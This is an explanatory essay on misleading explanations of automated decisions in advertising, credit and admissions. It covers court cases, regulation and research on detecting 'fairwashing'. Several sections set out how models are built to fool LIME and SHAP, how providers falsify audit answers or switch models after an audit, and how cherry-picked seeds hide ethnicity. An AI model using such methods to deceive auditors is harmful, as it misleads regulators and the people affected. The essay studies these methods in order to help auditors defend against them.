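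Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, examined the same kind of explanation but did not repeat the 2018 test. They asked 201 Facebook users to share the advertisements they saw in three rounds about a week apart. Some also told Facebook to show them less about parenting or body weight control. This did not significantly reduce the number of advertisements on those topics, and the explanations did not include the reason the advertisements kept coming. Most explanations of evidently local advertisements did not include a local target.

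Castleman and Korolova had not placed the advertisements, so they could not compare the explanations with the advertisers' real choices. They suspect that advertisers had often made few choices, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, had begun to let AI find an audience from people's browsing and purchases without detailed criteria from the advertiser. An explanation could then list every choice the advertiser made and still omit nearly everything that led the software to pick this user. Repeating the 2018 test today would not detect that omission.

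### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States must give an applicant the principal reasons for refusing her credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in its official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. Under this regulation, a lender may give more than the usual four reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

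Instead of comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, the lender can compare them with the average for people who only just qualified. To see how much this matters, suppose a lender requires 95 points and an applicant scores 64:

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just qualified | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | **10** | 24 | 4 |
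| Length of employment | 10 | 18 | **8** | 17 | **7** |
| Existing debt | 15 | 21 | **6** | 24 | **9** |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 10 | **5** | 7 | 2 |
| Length of residence | 6 | 10 | 4 | 11 | **5** |
| Rent payments | 8 | 11 | 3 | 14 | **6** |

The lender would give her the four largest shortfalls, in bold, as its reasons. The two lists have only debt and length of employment in common. If the lender compares her with everyone, she will not learn that her rent payments counted against her. The ban on leaving out a principal reason gives her little protection, because the choice of method determines which reasons are principal. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether lenders use the two methods in the guidance.

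Rent payments could be the most important factor that credit denial notices omit. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Even a notice that lists such a record gives only its ordinary name, such as "rent payments", so the applicant cannot tell whether the factor disadvantages one ethnic group more than others.

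The notice also need not state how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The shorter wording is harmless if a longer period always helps the applicant, but Barocas and colleagues point out that a model can learn less regular patterns. It might give a higher score to people who have been in their job for two to four years than to those who have stayed for five or more. Someone refused after six years would read "length of employment" and probably conclude that she should stay longer.

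Barocas and colleagues identify other assumptions that make such explanations less useful than they look. One is that a person can change a single factor and keep the rest fixed. An applicant who learns that her income is too low might move to a better-paid job, which would reset her length of employment and could get her refused again. The lender's explanation would have been true, but it would have left out what she needed to keep unchanged. Another assumption is that the model will stay the same, when the lender may retrain it while she is following the advice. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed.

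Another assumption is that credit is the only thing at stake. A person considering a new job for its health insurance would be unwise to stay in her old one just to increase her length of employment. None of these problems requires intent to mislead, and an auditor who checked only whether the model really used the stated factors would miss them all.

The CFPB once gave lenders more specific advice about AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency warned that ticking a reason on the official sample form was enough only if that reason was specific and was a principal reason for the decision. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still disclose their actual reasons, because that duty comes from the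 regulation. But they lost the agency's clearest statement of how the duty applies to AI, which applicants could have cited in a complaint.

Some states are adding their own requirements. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help the applicant with the missing rent payments, since she would see the record. But she still couldn't tell from a full list of data which items mattered most, and a bank could bury an important one among hundreds.

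### A credit score that did not match the decision

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave her seemed to contradict this decision, because it included a score and showed very good credit standing. Dun & Bradstreet also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

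The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes CK's long effort to get a better answer. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company objected that this was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had broken European data protection law by not giving her meaningful information, or at least by not justifying its refusal. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city declined, saying the company had already met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

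CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the company would also have to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court saw "clear indications" that the company's information was factually wrong. It asked the Court of Justice whether CK had a right to enough information to verify what the company had told her.

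In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. If the result CK received was not the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had arrived at the one behind the refusal.

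The word "actually" matters to anyone given a convenient explanation. A provider that explained a second model, as in the bouncer problem, would not be describing the procedure it had applied. An explanation that concealed the use of a person's ethnicity would also fail, because she could not tell which of her data had been used. Proxies are harder to catch, because if a model used postcodes, a truthful explanation could mention them without mentioning their link to ethnicity.

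The judgment also leaves providers some choice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. It did not specify which differences the company would have to mention. A bank in the situation Hinns and colleagues describe could offer the counterfactual that changes income and employment and omit the one that changes gender. CK could object that this answer did not reveal all the data used, but only if she first suspected that something was missing.

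The Court ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austria may not apply a rule that automatically denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This procedure lets someone other than the provider compare the explanation with how the model actually works, although the applicant may have to rely on the authority's ability to do so.

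The Court left it to the Vienna court to establish whether there was a discrepancy, and did not find that Dun & Bradstreet had lied. It mentioned an innocent possibility, that the company had not given CK the profile it had prepared for the phone company. The Court interprets European law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

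### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. If an admissions officer read the model's score before making his own decision, a university could argue that the right did not apply. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers many such cases. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes university admission, recruitment and most credit scoring.

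Article 86 requires the organisation to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. It does not prescribe a method for choosing those elements, so much depends on who chooses them, as with the principal reasons for refusing credit. The article applies only where European law does not already provide such a right, so CK would still have had to rely on data protection law.

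The Act as adopted in 2024 said that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as admissions and credit. The proposal would delay the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. A university could therefore argue that nobody can use the right in Article 86 until the definition it depends on is in force.

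### Race and stated reasons at Harvard

The lawsuit that most closely examined a university's reasons concerned Harvard, where admissions staff, not software, read and rated the applications. The case still matters for AI because the two sides disagreed about whether a respectable reason was hiding the influence of race, and they tried to settle the question with statistics.

The organisation Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Harvard's staff gave each applicant several ratings, including an academic rating and a personal one that covered traits such as courage, kindness and likability. On average, Asian American applicants had better academic ratings than white applicants but worse personal ratings. Lipton cited only an opinion article about Harvard, but the court could examine the ratings themselves, using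 six years of admissions data that Harvard had to hand over.

Each side hired an economist. Peter Arcidiacono, for Students for Fair Admissions, left the personal rating out of his main analysis because he believed race had influenced it. He found a penalty for Asian American applicants. David Card, for Harvard, included the rating and found no statistically significant penalty.

Both choices can mislead. Suppose that being Asian American lowered an applicant's personal rating, and that the lower rating led to her rejection. An analysis that compared her only with applicants who had the same personal rating would show no penalty. But if the ratings accurately reflected differences in recommendations and essays, an analysis that left the ratings out would show a penalty that didn't exist. The data could not fully settle which analysis was right, because nobody had an independent measure of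 courage or kindness. An auditor of an admissions model has the same difficulty when one of the model's inputs is a human opinion.

Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans and thought that recommendations from teachers and school counsellors might account for part of the gap in personal ratings. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2020. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard by six votes to two, holding that its open use of race as one factor among many was unlawful. The majority objected, among other things, that the program had no measurable goals or end date and relied on racial stereotypes. It did not decide whether the personal rating concealed a penalty against Asian Americans.

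Harvard's supporters can point out that the trial court examined the accusation of hidden discrimination and rejected it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on that court's findings in her dissent. Harvard's critics can answer that the personal ratings were never fully explained and that Harvard's description of its policy was misleading. Harvard maintained that race could help an applicant but never count against one. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for the others. Both descriptions can fit the same set of decisions, so this dispute is about framing.

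The ruling also applies to proxies for race. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they tie it to a quality such as determination. Roberts warned them not to use essays to restore the system that the Court had struck down, and quoted an older decision: "What cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." A university that scored essays with a language model could have trouble showing that it had complied, because the model might cite an applicant's determination in its written reasons whether or not her ethnicity had also affected the score.

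### Admissions software

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a program called GRADE to help review doctoral applications. It learned from earlier decisions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each applicant. Reviewers saw this score and the features of the application that had influenced it most. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen estimated in 2014 that GRADE reduced the time spent on reviews by at least 74%, mainly because reviewers could concentrate on borderline cases.

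GRADE's explanations were for the committee, not for the applicants. A reviewer could learn from an accurate explanation what made an applicant resemble those the department had admitted before, but not whether earlier committees had good reasons for their preferences. If they had favoured graduates of certain universities partly because of who studied there, the explanation would have named the university but not that reason. Reviewers who spent less time on each file also had less opportunity to notice the omission. The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, after critics raised concerns that it could reproduce past inequalities.

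The screening program at St George's shows that such concerns are realistic. A rejected applicant could not have told from her result how the program treated her name, and it took two insiders to expose this.

### Deliberate manipulation

None of these cases proves that an organisation deliberately manipulated an explanation of an AI decision. CK's case comes closest, because a court suspected that the information she received was false. But a company can send out the wrong score through carelessness, and the Court of Justice did not settle the facts. Facebook deliberately chose not to list purchased data, but it acknowledged this and gave a reason. The Harvard case did not involve AI.

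A proven case would be hard to find even if manipulation were common. CK could point to a contradiction because she was refused a €10 contract despite an apparently excellent score. Most people who receive a selective explanation have no such clue, and a company can resist requests to see its model or its other decisions by citing trade secrets or other people's privacy. The Court of Justice ruled on CK's questions more than five years after she had won the right to an explanation, and few people would pursue a phone contract for that long.

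Access to the model would not be enough to prove intent. An investigator might discover that a bank had omitted the counterfactual about gender, but the bank could answer that its software had happened to produce another one first. To refute this, the investigator would need evidence that the bank had chosen between explanations, such as a log of those it had generated and discarded, or an email about which to send. A bank that did not want to be caught would have no reason to keep such records.

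Courts also have little need to decide whether an explanation was meant to deceive. Someone who proves that a lender discriminated against her can win without showing that the lender meant its letter to hide this. A company that gives an inadequate explanation breaks European data protection law whatever its motive. Lawyers therefore have little reason to spend time and money proving deception, and a company that did deceive people might lose in court without a judge ruling on its intentions.

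## Tests of methods for detecting concealment

An auditor can test a provider's decisions, to find out whether ethnicity affected them or one group fared worse than another. She can also test its explanations, to find out whether they describe the decisions honestly. The results can differ, because one university might discriminate and admit it in every letter while another treats everyone alike but sends out careless explanations. Which tests she can run depends on what she can see:

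| What the auditor can see | Tests of explanations | Tests of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and past decisions | Fidelity within each group | Outcome gap among past applicants |
| The model's answers to her queries | Checks on LIME and SHAP | Paired tests, comparison with other data |
| The model itself | Repeating the provider's calculations | Paired tests that the provider cannot observe |

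Researchers usually evaluate such tests by simulating a dishonest provider with public datasets such as Adult and COMPAS. Because they know what the provider is hiding, they can count the auditor's mistakes. But a good result shows only that a test detects the deceptions its inventors thought of.

### Comparing fidelity between groups

Overall fidelity does not reveal fairwashing, but *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* suggested that fidelity might be low within particular groups. In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned this idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. People who suspect discrimination give the auditor their files and decisions, and the company supplies rules that supposedly explain them. The auditor applies the rules to the same files, without access to the model, and calculates two rates for each group:

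T = share of the people accepted by the model whom the rules also accept

F = share of the people rejected by the model whom the rules accept

Perfect rules would have a T of 100% and an F of 0%. With the remainders, 1 − T and 1 − F, each group has four numbers. The test measures how far the groups' numbers differ, using a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

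Here p is each of one group's four numbers in turn, and q is the other group's corresponding number. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the company has doctored the rules.

Suppose a model accepts 50% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants. If T is 90% and F is 10% in both groups, the divergence is zero. Suppose the company then chooses rules that raise F to 40% among minority applicants only. These rules accept 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of minority applicants, the same share as in the majority, but the divergence rises to 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.23. The test would also expose the admissions example, where fidelity was 97.5% overall but 75% within the minority.

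Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this on three datasets, with four types of model and two types of explanation. The divergence generally rose as the rules hid more of the gap. For example, when decision trees explaining a random forest trained on COMPAS showed a gap only half as large, the divergence was four times as high. The test hardly worked on the bank marketing data. For decision trees explaining one type of model, the average divergence was 0.035 with what the researchers call 5% fairwashing and 0.034 with 50%. That model's outcome gap was only seven points, so there was little of it to hide.

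A company that knows about the test can look for rules whose divergence stays below the threshold. One COMPAS model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could find high-fidelity rules that showed no gap and still passed. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest rules it could find showed a gap of 10.7 points, so it could hide only half of the gap. The researchers conclude that their test is robust against such a company. But for the same model and type of explanation, rules with only 5% fairwashing had an average divergence of 0.101. The 0.1 threshold that limited evasion would therefore also have flagged about half of these almost honest rules.

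Honest rules can fail the test because they are imperfect, and they can also understate the gap. The main theorem in *Washing The Unwashable* states that an explanation of an unfair model always does so. The proof establishes something narrower, which applies when T and F are the same in both groups:

gap in the rules = (T − F) × gap in the model

With a T of 90% and an F of 10%, a gap of 30 points shrinks to 24 even though nobody has manipulated anything. The gap stays the same if the rules are perfect, an exception included in the proof. It can also stay the same if the rules make errors that cancel out. For example, if they wrongly accept one person and wrongly reject another in each group, the acceptance rates do not change. The theorem therefore does not rule out honest explanation, but it does mean that a smaller gap in the rules is not evidence of intent.

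The same formula implies that a company could evade the test by offering crude rules. If the rules have a T of 75% and an F of 25% in both groups, they hide half of the gap, but the divergence is still zero. An auditor would have to reject them for their low fidelity instead.

Even when the test works, it shows only that the explanation is suspicious. The auditor already has the decisions, so if she knows who belongs to which group, she can calculate the model's outcome gap without any explanation. Both the test and this calculation require a fair sample of applicants. The researchers drew theirs at random, but real complainants would mostly be people the model had rejected, and a sample without accepted applicants has no outcome gap and no T. The test also cannot detect an omitted influence if the rules reproduce every decision through a proxy, because their fidelity is then perfect in both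 groups.

### Paired tests

In a *paired test*, an auditor who can run the model changes only the ethnicity entry in an applicant's file and compares the decisions on the two versions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, a single changed decision proves that the entry affected the decision.

To see what this test misses, suppose three universities each have 100 majority and 100 minority applicants. All of the minority applicants, and none of the majority applicants, attended one of three schools. The pass mark is 50 points. In each group of 100, 20 applicants have marks worth at least 56 points, 20 have between 50 and 56, and 20 have between 44 and 50.

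| What the model does | Majority admitted | Minority admitted | Outcome gap | Decisions changed by the paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts six points for ethnicity | 40 | 20 | 20 points | 40 of 200 |
| Deducts six points for the three schools | 40 | 20 | 20 points | 0 of 200 |
| Deducts six points for ethnicity, adds six for the three schools | 40 | 40 | 0 points | 40 of 200 |

The paired test detects both models that use ethnicity directly, including the one with equal admission rates. It does not flag the model that penalises the three schools, although minority applicants do just as badly under it as under an open deduction for ethnicity. The auditor can detect that harm only by measuring the outcome gap separately, and she could not identify its cause from the gap alone.

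An auditor can extend the paired test to names by changing the name along with the ethnicity entry. She can change the school too, but the result is harder to interpret because a school also indicates how demanding an applicant's courses were. If the decision changed, that would prove that the school mattered, but not that the model used it as a substitute for ethnicity.

### Defending LIME and SHAP

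Auditors can also use their queries to calculate LIME or SHAP values themselves instead of accepting the provider's, but the results can still mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) found that a model could appear unbiased under both methods while basing its decisions on race alone.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a defence based on *conditional anomaly detection*, which looks for decisions that are unusual for the kind of file in question. The auditor collects realistic files and records the model's decisions on them. For each altered file that LIME or SHAP creates, a program finds the 15 most similar realistic files and calculates a score:

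score = distance to neighbours with the other decision / (distance to neighbours with the other decision + distance to neighbours with the same decision)

Suppose the model accepts an altered file whose accepted neighbours are at a distance of 2 and whose rejected neighbours are at a distance of 6. The score is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so the decision matches those for the most similar files. If the distances were reversed, the score would be 0.25. The program compares the altered files' scores with those of realistic files it has set aside. If the altered files score much lower overall, the model is probably treating them differently from realistic ones, and the auditor should not trust the explanation.

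The researchers tested the program on COMPAS, German credit data and data on crime in American communities, with both honest and deceptive models. With the right threshold, it could identify every deceptive model without flagging an honest one. For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because one honest model scored 0.11 and some deceptive ones scored only 0.12. These scores varied by about 0.01 when the researchers repeated the experiment, so a slightly different run could have produced a mistake. The researchers also knew which models were deceptive when they worked out these ranges, and a real auditor would not know that.

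A second program is meant to repair the explanation by discarding altered files with low scores, generating replacements and recalculating the LIME or SHAP values. On COMPAS, this brought race back among the most important features. In one test of LIME on the crime data, the sensitive feature rose in the ranking but not to first place, where it should have been.

Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic files can be expensive to collect and that a company may charge for queries. LIME alone used 5,000 altered copies per person in their experiments, and that many queries could alert the company. They did not test a model that deceives the auditor only occasionally. Each of their deceptive models based its real decisions on a single sensitive feature, which is an extreme case. A model in which ethnicity changed only a few close decisions would probably be harder to detect.

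In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach, multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They had noticed that as the deception improves, SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually than LIME, which fails abruptly. On COMPAS, the combined explanations remained more than 80% accurate until deception quality reached about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, after which their accuracy declined gradually.

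Multiplying the SHAP and LIME values can itself hide an influence. If a deception reduces the SHAP value for race to zero, the product is zero however high the LIME value is. The researchers treat SHAP values as numbers between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, like the −4.5 for ethnicity in the admissions example. If both values are negative, their product is positive, so a feature that counted against an applicant could appear to have helped her.

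The larger weakness is that Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME, which combines LIME and SHAP, only against deceptions designed for one of those two methods. They had planned to build a deception aimed at SHLIME but found the task too large, so they could not compare the three methods on equal terms. They also leave open whether SHLIME explains non-deceptive models as well as LIME and SHAP do.

A paired test checks the decisions themselves, which neither defence does. Both approaches depend on the model treating the auditor's queries the same way as real applications.

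### Answers prepared for the auditor

Auditors usually have to notify a company in advance, and the company can use the notice to prepare better-looking answers, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They studied whether an auditor could detect this by comparing the answers with what she already knows. For example, if she has records of people whose employment status she knows, she can check how often a model that predicts employment is wrong about them. An unusually high error rate would suggest that the company has falsified some answers.

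The auditor's knowledge doesn't help her detect falsified answers if the company shares it. The researchers prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that are both fair and credible, as long as such answers exist. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for an audit. Private data help only if they show a gap in outcomes between groups. If the true outcomes in the auditor's data are equal between groups, falsifying the answers to make them fairer does not make them look less credible.

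The auditor also has to tolerate some errors, because a model makes them even when the company reports its decisions honestly. Suppose she accepts an error rate of up to 20% in an audit of 1,000 people, and the company's real model gets 12% of them wrong. The company can falsify 80 answers without exceeding the limit. If it reports 80 rejections as acceptances in a group of 400, that group's acceptance rate appears to rise by 20 percentage points.

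In experiments with American census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could typically hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero for one easy task, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. For the other tasks, companies could still hide some of the gap even in the largest audits. University admission would probably be harder still, because nobody has a list of applicants who should have got in.

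An auditor without such a list can compare the company's answers with its treatment of real users. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, call this a *two-source audit*. One source is the interface that the company provides for audits. The other is a source that the company does not control or cannot easily tailor to the auditor, such as its public website. They mention that a comparison of this kind found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data service and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. They also prove that an auditor with only the official source cannot detect a manipulation that makes the answers fair enough to pass.

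A two-source audit checks separately whether the answers are unfair and whether they are manipulated. The auditor calculates a fairness measure from the official answers, then counts how often they differ from the other source's. The sources need not match perfectly. A hiring system's audit interface might have an entry for gender while its public form accepts only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess the applicant's gender from the first name. She then needs to know how often such guesses are wrong, and she must not get this figure from the company, because it could exaggerate the error rate to make its own falsifications look like bad guesses.

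The researchers simulated such an audit on the Adult data. The real model gave women favourable decisions 24% as often as it gave them to men, and the company hid this by falsifying 32% of its rejections of women. The auditor guessed gender from the last letter of a first name and was right 94.2% of the time. When she used 127 of her 750 queries to compare the sources, she had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. Using about 340 raised the chance to 100%, but left so few queries for measuring fairness that the measure's margin of error was 57%.

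The figure of 70% is hard to reconcile with the researchers' formula. An honest company would cause about 7 disagreements through wrong guesses (127 × 0.058), and the formula predicts about 43 for the dishonest one, a difference the auditor could hardly miss. The simulation may have included complications that the formula leaves out. Either way, the result depends on the company not recognising the auditor when she uses its public website. In admissions, the other source could be decision letters collected from applicants, which the university sent before it knew anyone would compare them.

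### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every question honestly and then switch to a different model. Verma gives a formula for how much it could then widen the outcome gap without contradicting any decision that the auditor has seen:

increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

N is the number of decisions the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of people in the audit, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the model admits 200 from the majority and 150 from the minority, a gap of 10 percentage points. The company can widen the gap by admitting any of the 300 rejected majority applicants or rejecting any of the 150 admitted minority applicants, so N is 450. If the auditor checks 100 of these 450 people, the company can still widen the gap by (N − B) / s = (450 − 100) / 500, or 70 percentage points. To prevent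 any increase, the auditor would have to check all 450.

This calculation assumes that the auditor checks only people whose decisions the company might want to change. A random sample of 100 would include about 45 of them, which would let the company widen the outcome gap by 81 points. If the auditor must choose a sample that reflects the model's real outcome gap, she also checks some people whose decisions the company would leave alone. In the example, if she takes 50 people from each group and allows the gap in her sample to differ from the real one by up to five points, the company can widen the outcome gap by 78.5 points.

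The bound applies to a company that can change any decision and cares only about widening the gap. This is unrealistic, since no university, for example, would admit every majority applicant just to discriminate. When Verma tested ordinary models on three datasets, the gap increased by much less than the bound allows. For logistic regression on COMPAS, a company could widen the gap very little once the audit covered more than about 50 people. Logistic regression applies one formula to everyone, so changing it for unaudited people tends to change the audited decisions too. Neural networks are more flexible, and the choice of whom to audit mattered more for them.

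### Access to the model itself

Many of these problems arise because the company answers the auditor's questions. If it gives her the model instead, she can run as many paired tests as she likes on her own computer without the company seeing which files she uses. If the model is a simple weighted sum, she can read the six-point deduction from the formula.

She still has to establish that the university uses this model for its decisions. One way is to run real applicants' files through her copy and compare the results with the decisions they received. If she checks 500 randomly chosen applicants and every decision matches, she can be 95% confident that the copy and the deployed model disagree on fewer than 0.6% of the applicants in the pool she sampled. She would have to repeat the comparison to detect a later change of model.

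Access to the model's internals can also help with proxies, because the auditor can look for patterns linked to race, as Karvonen and Marks did with language models. She could not do this with queries alone. But she has to find the right pattern first, and the model may still use race even if she finds none.

Checking the explanations is a separate task from testing the model. In the cherry-picking audits by Hinns and colleagues, a paired test could have established whether the model used sex. To establish whether the provider had avoided mentioning sex, the auditor would also have needed the explanations that the provider discarded.

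## Safeguards that limit the explainer's choice in advance

An auditor cannot examine explanations that a provider discarded without recording. Some safeguards therefore try to leave the provider few explanations to discard, by fixing the method for producing them before anyone knows which would suit the provider. Scientists do something similar when they register an analysis plan before an experiment. Other safeguards do without a separate explanation or let someone other than the provider choose it.

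| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Who must cooperate | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure published in advance | Choosing a convenient explanation for each case | Provider, and ideally a regulator | Nowhere yet; related tests on one public dataset |
| Cryptographic proof | Explaining a different model, or running the method wrongly | Provider, and someone to check the proof | Public datasets |
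| Interpretable model | Leaving out something the model uses | Provider, and any company that supplies the model | A city's welfare office |
| Recommendation with a known result | Advice that costs more than it brings | Provider | Simulations |
| Independent explainer | Selection in the provider's interest | Provider, and an outside body | The same welfare office |
| Right to ask about a factor | Silence about that factor | Provider and explainee | Six law students |

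### Publishing the procedure

Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers describe their whole procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. Each item rules out a different way of choosing:

| What the provider states | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|
| The model | Switch to an equally accurate model with more convenient explanations |
| The explanation program and its settings | Quietly forbid changes to ethnicity |
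| The ranking criterion | Adopt a new criterion after seeing the results |
| The tie-breaking rule | Pick whichever of the tied explanations omits ethnicity |
| The random seeds | Rerun the program until ethnicity disappears |
| The computing budget | Stop searching when a convenient explanation turns up |

The timing of a commitment matters as much as its content. Suppose a university uses a program that leaves ethnicity out of a random 20% of its counterfactuals, and 100 rejected applicants ask for one. If the university can run the program 50 times for each applicant, it will almost always find a counterfactual that omits ethnicity. If it has to announce one random seed for all the applicants before it sees their files, it can expect only about 20 such counterfactuals. If it secretly tries 50 seeds on the files and announces the one that omits ethnicity most often, it can expect about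 29.

An auditor who repeats the calculation with the announced seed will get the same 29 and find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a result confirms only that the stated procedure could have produced it, not that the provider tried nothing else. They suggest that a policy should determine the seeds, for example through a list declared in advance.

Trial runs can influence the other items too. The university could test ten ranking criteria on last year's applicants and adopt the one whose explanations mention ethnicity least often. Even an innocent-looking rule can hide ethnicity's influence. Our applicant could have got in with a higher essay mark, a different ethnicity or higher grades, and these explanations tie because each changes one feature. A university that breaks ties alphabetically would tell her only about her essay. If it had to report all tied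 explanations, she would also learn about the deduction.

For this reason, Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on standard procedures for each field, such as banking. Goethals and colleagues argue that providers should not make this choice alone and that the people affected should have a say. In the short term, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings. They cite research in which most developers chose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. A standard would therefore help honest providers too.

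These safeguards require little computation, but auditors need the code and the model, which a company may consider trade secrets. A uniform procedure will also give some applicants less useful advice than a well-meaning adviser would choose for them.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, show how a provider could keep its model secret and still prove that it ran an agreed method. Their system uses LIME and works as follows:

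1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a *commitment*, a short string calculated from the numbers inside its model. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the bank cannot later swap in another model that matches it.
2. The customer sends her file and a random number. The bank adds this to a secret random number of its own, to which it has also committed. The sum determines which altered copies of her file LIME will use, so neither side can control the selection.
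3. The bank returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a piece of data that proves the bank did the calculation correctly with the committed model, without revealing the model.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof.

Committing to a model in advance would stop the trick in the bouncer problem, where the provider explains a model it did not use for the decision. It would also stop a company from switching models after an audit, provided everyone sees the same commitment. It works for a single person, unlike the comparisons in which applicants pool their letters.

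The bank needed at most about a minute and a half on a 64-processor server to produce a proof for a neural network. At that speed, the server would need about ten days to explain 10,000 decisions. The customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check the 13-kilobyte proof. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units each, and Yadav and colleagues tested the system only on public datasets.

They also tested a version for people far from the pass mark. When nearly all the altered copies of a file are rejected, LIME has little to explain. This version first looks for a nearby file with the opposite decision, then explains the model's behaviour there. Its explanations were at least as accurate, but each proof took almost five minutes.

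A valid proof does not guarantee that the explanation mentions ethnicity. LIME lists only the features with the largest weights, five in these experiments, so a correct explanation would omit ethnicity if it ranked sixth or if the model used a proxy instead. Yadav and colleagues add that their system cannot detect a model trained to discriminate while producing harmless explanations. To rule this out, the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model. If an admissions officer overrules the model, the proof covers only the model's decision, which is not the one the applicant received.

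### Using a model that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use models simple enough to serve as their own explanations. If the university publishes its formula, the formula will include "minus six points for ethnic minority applicants", and no choice of explanation method can remove that term.

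Rudin rejects the common belief that such models must be less accurate. Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

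One model predicts arrest for people who match its rules and no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. The rules also show that sex affects the prediction, so a defendant can object to its use. Long questionnaires also leave more room for data-entry errors. If clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

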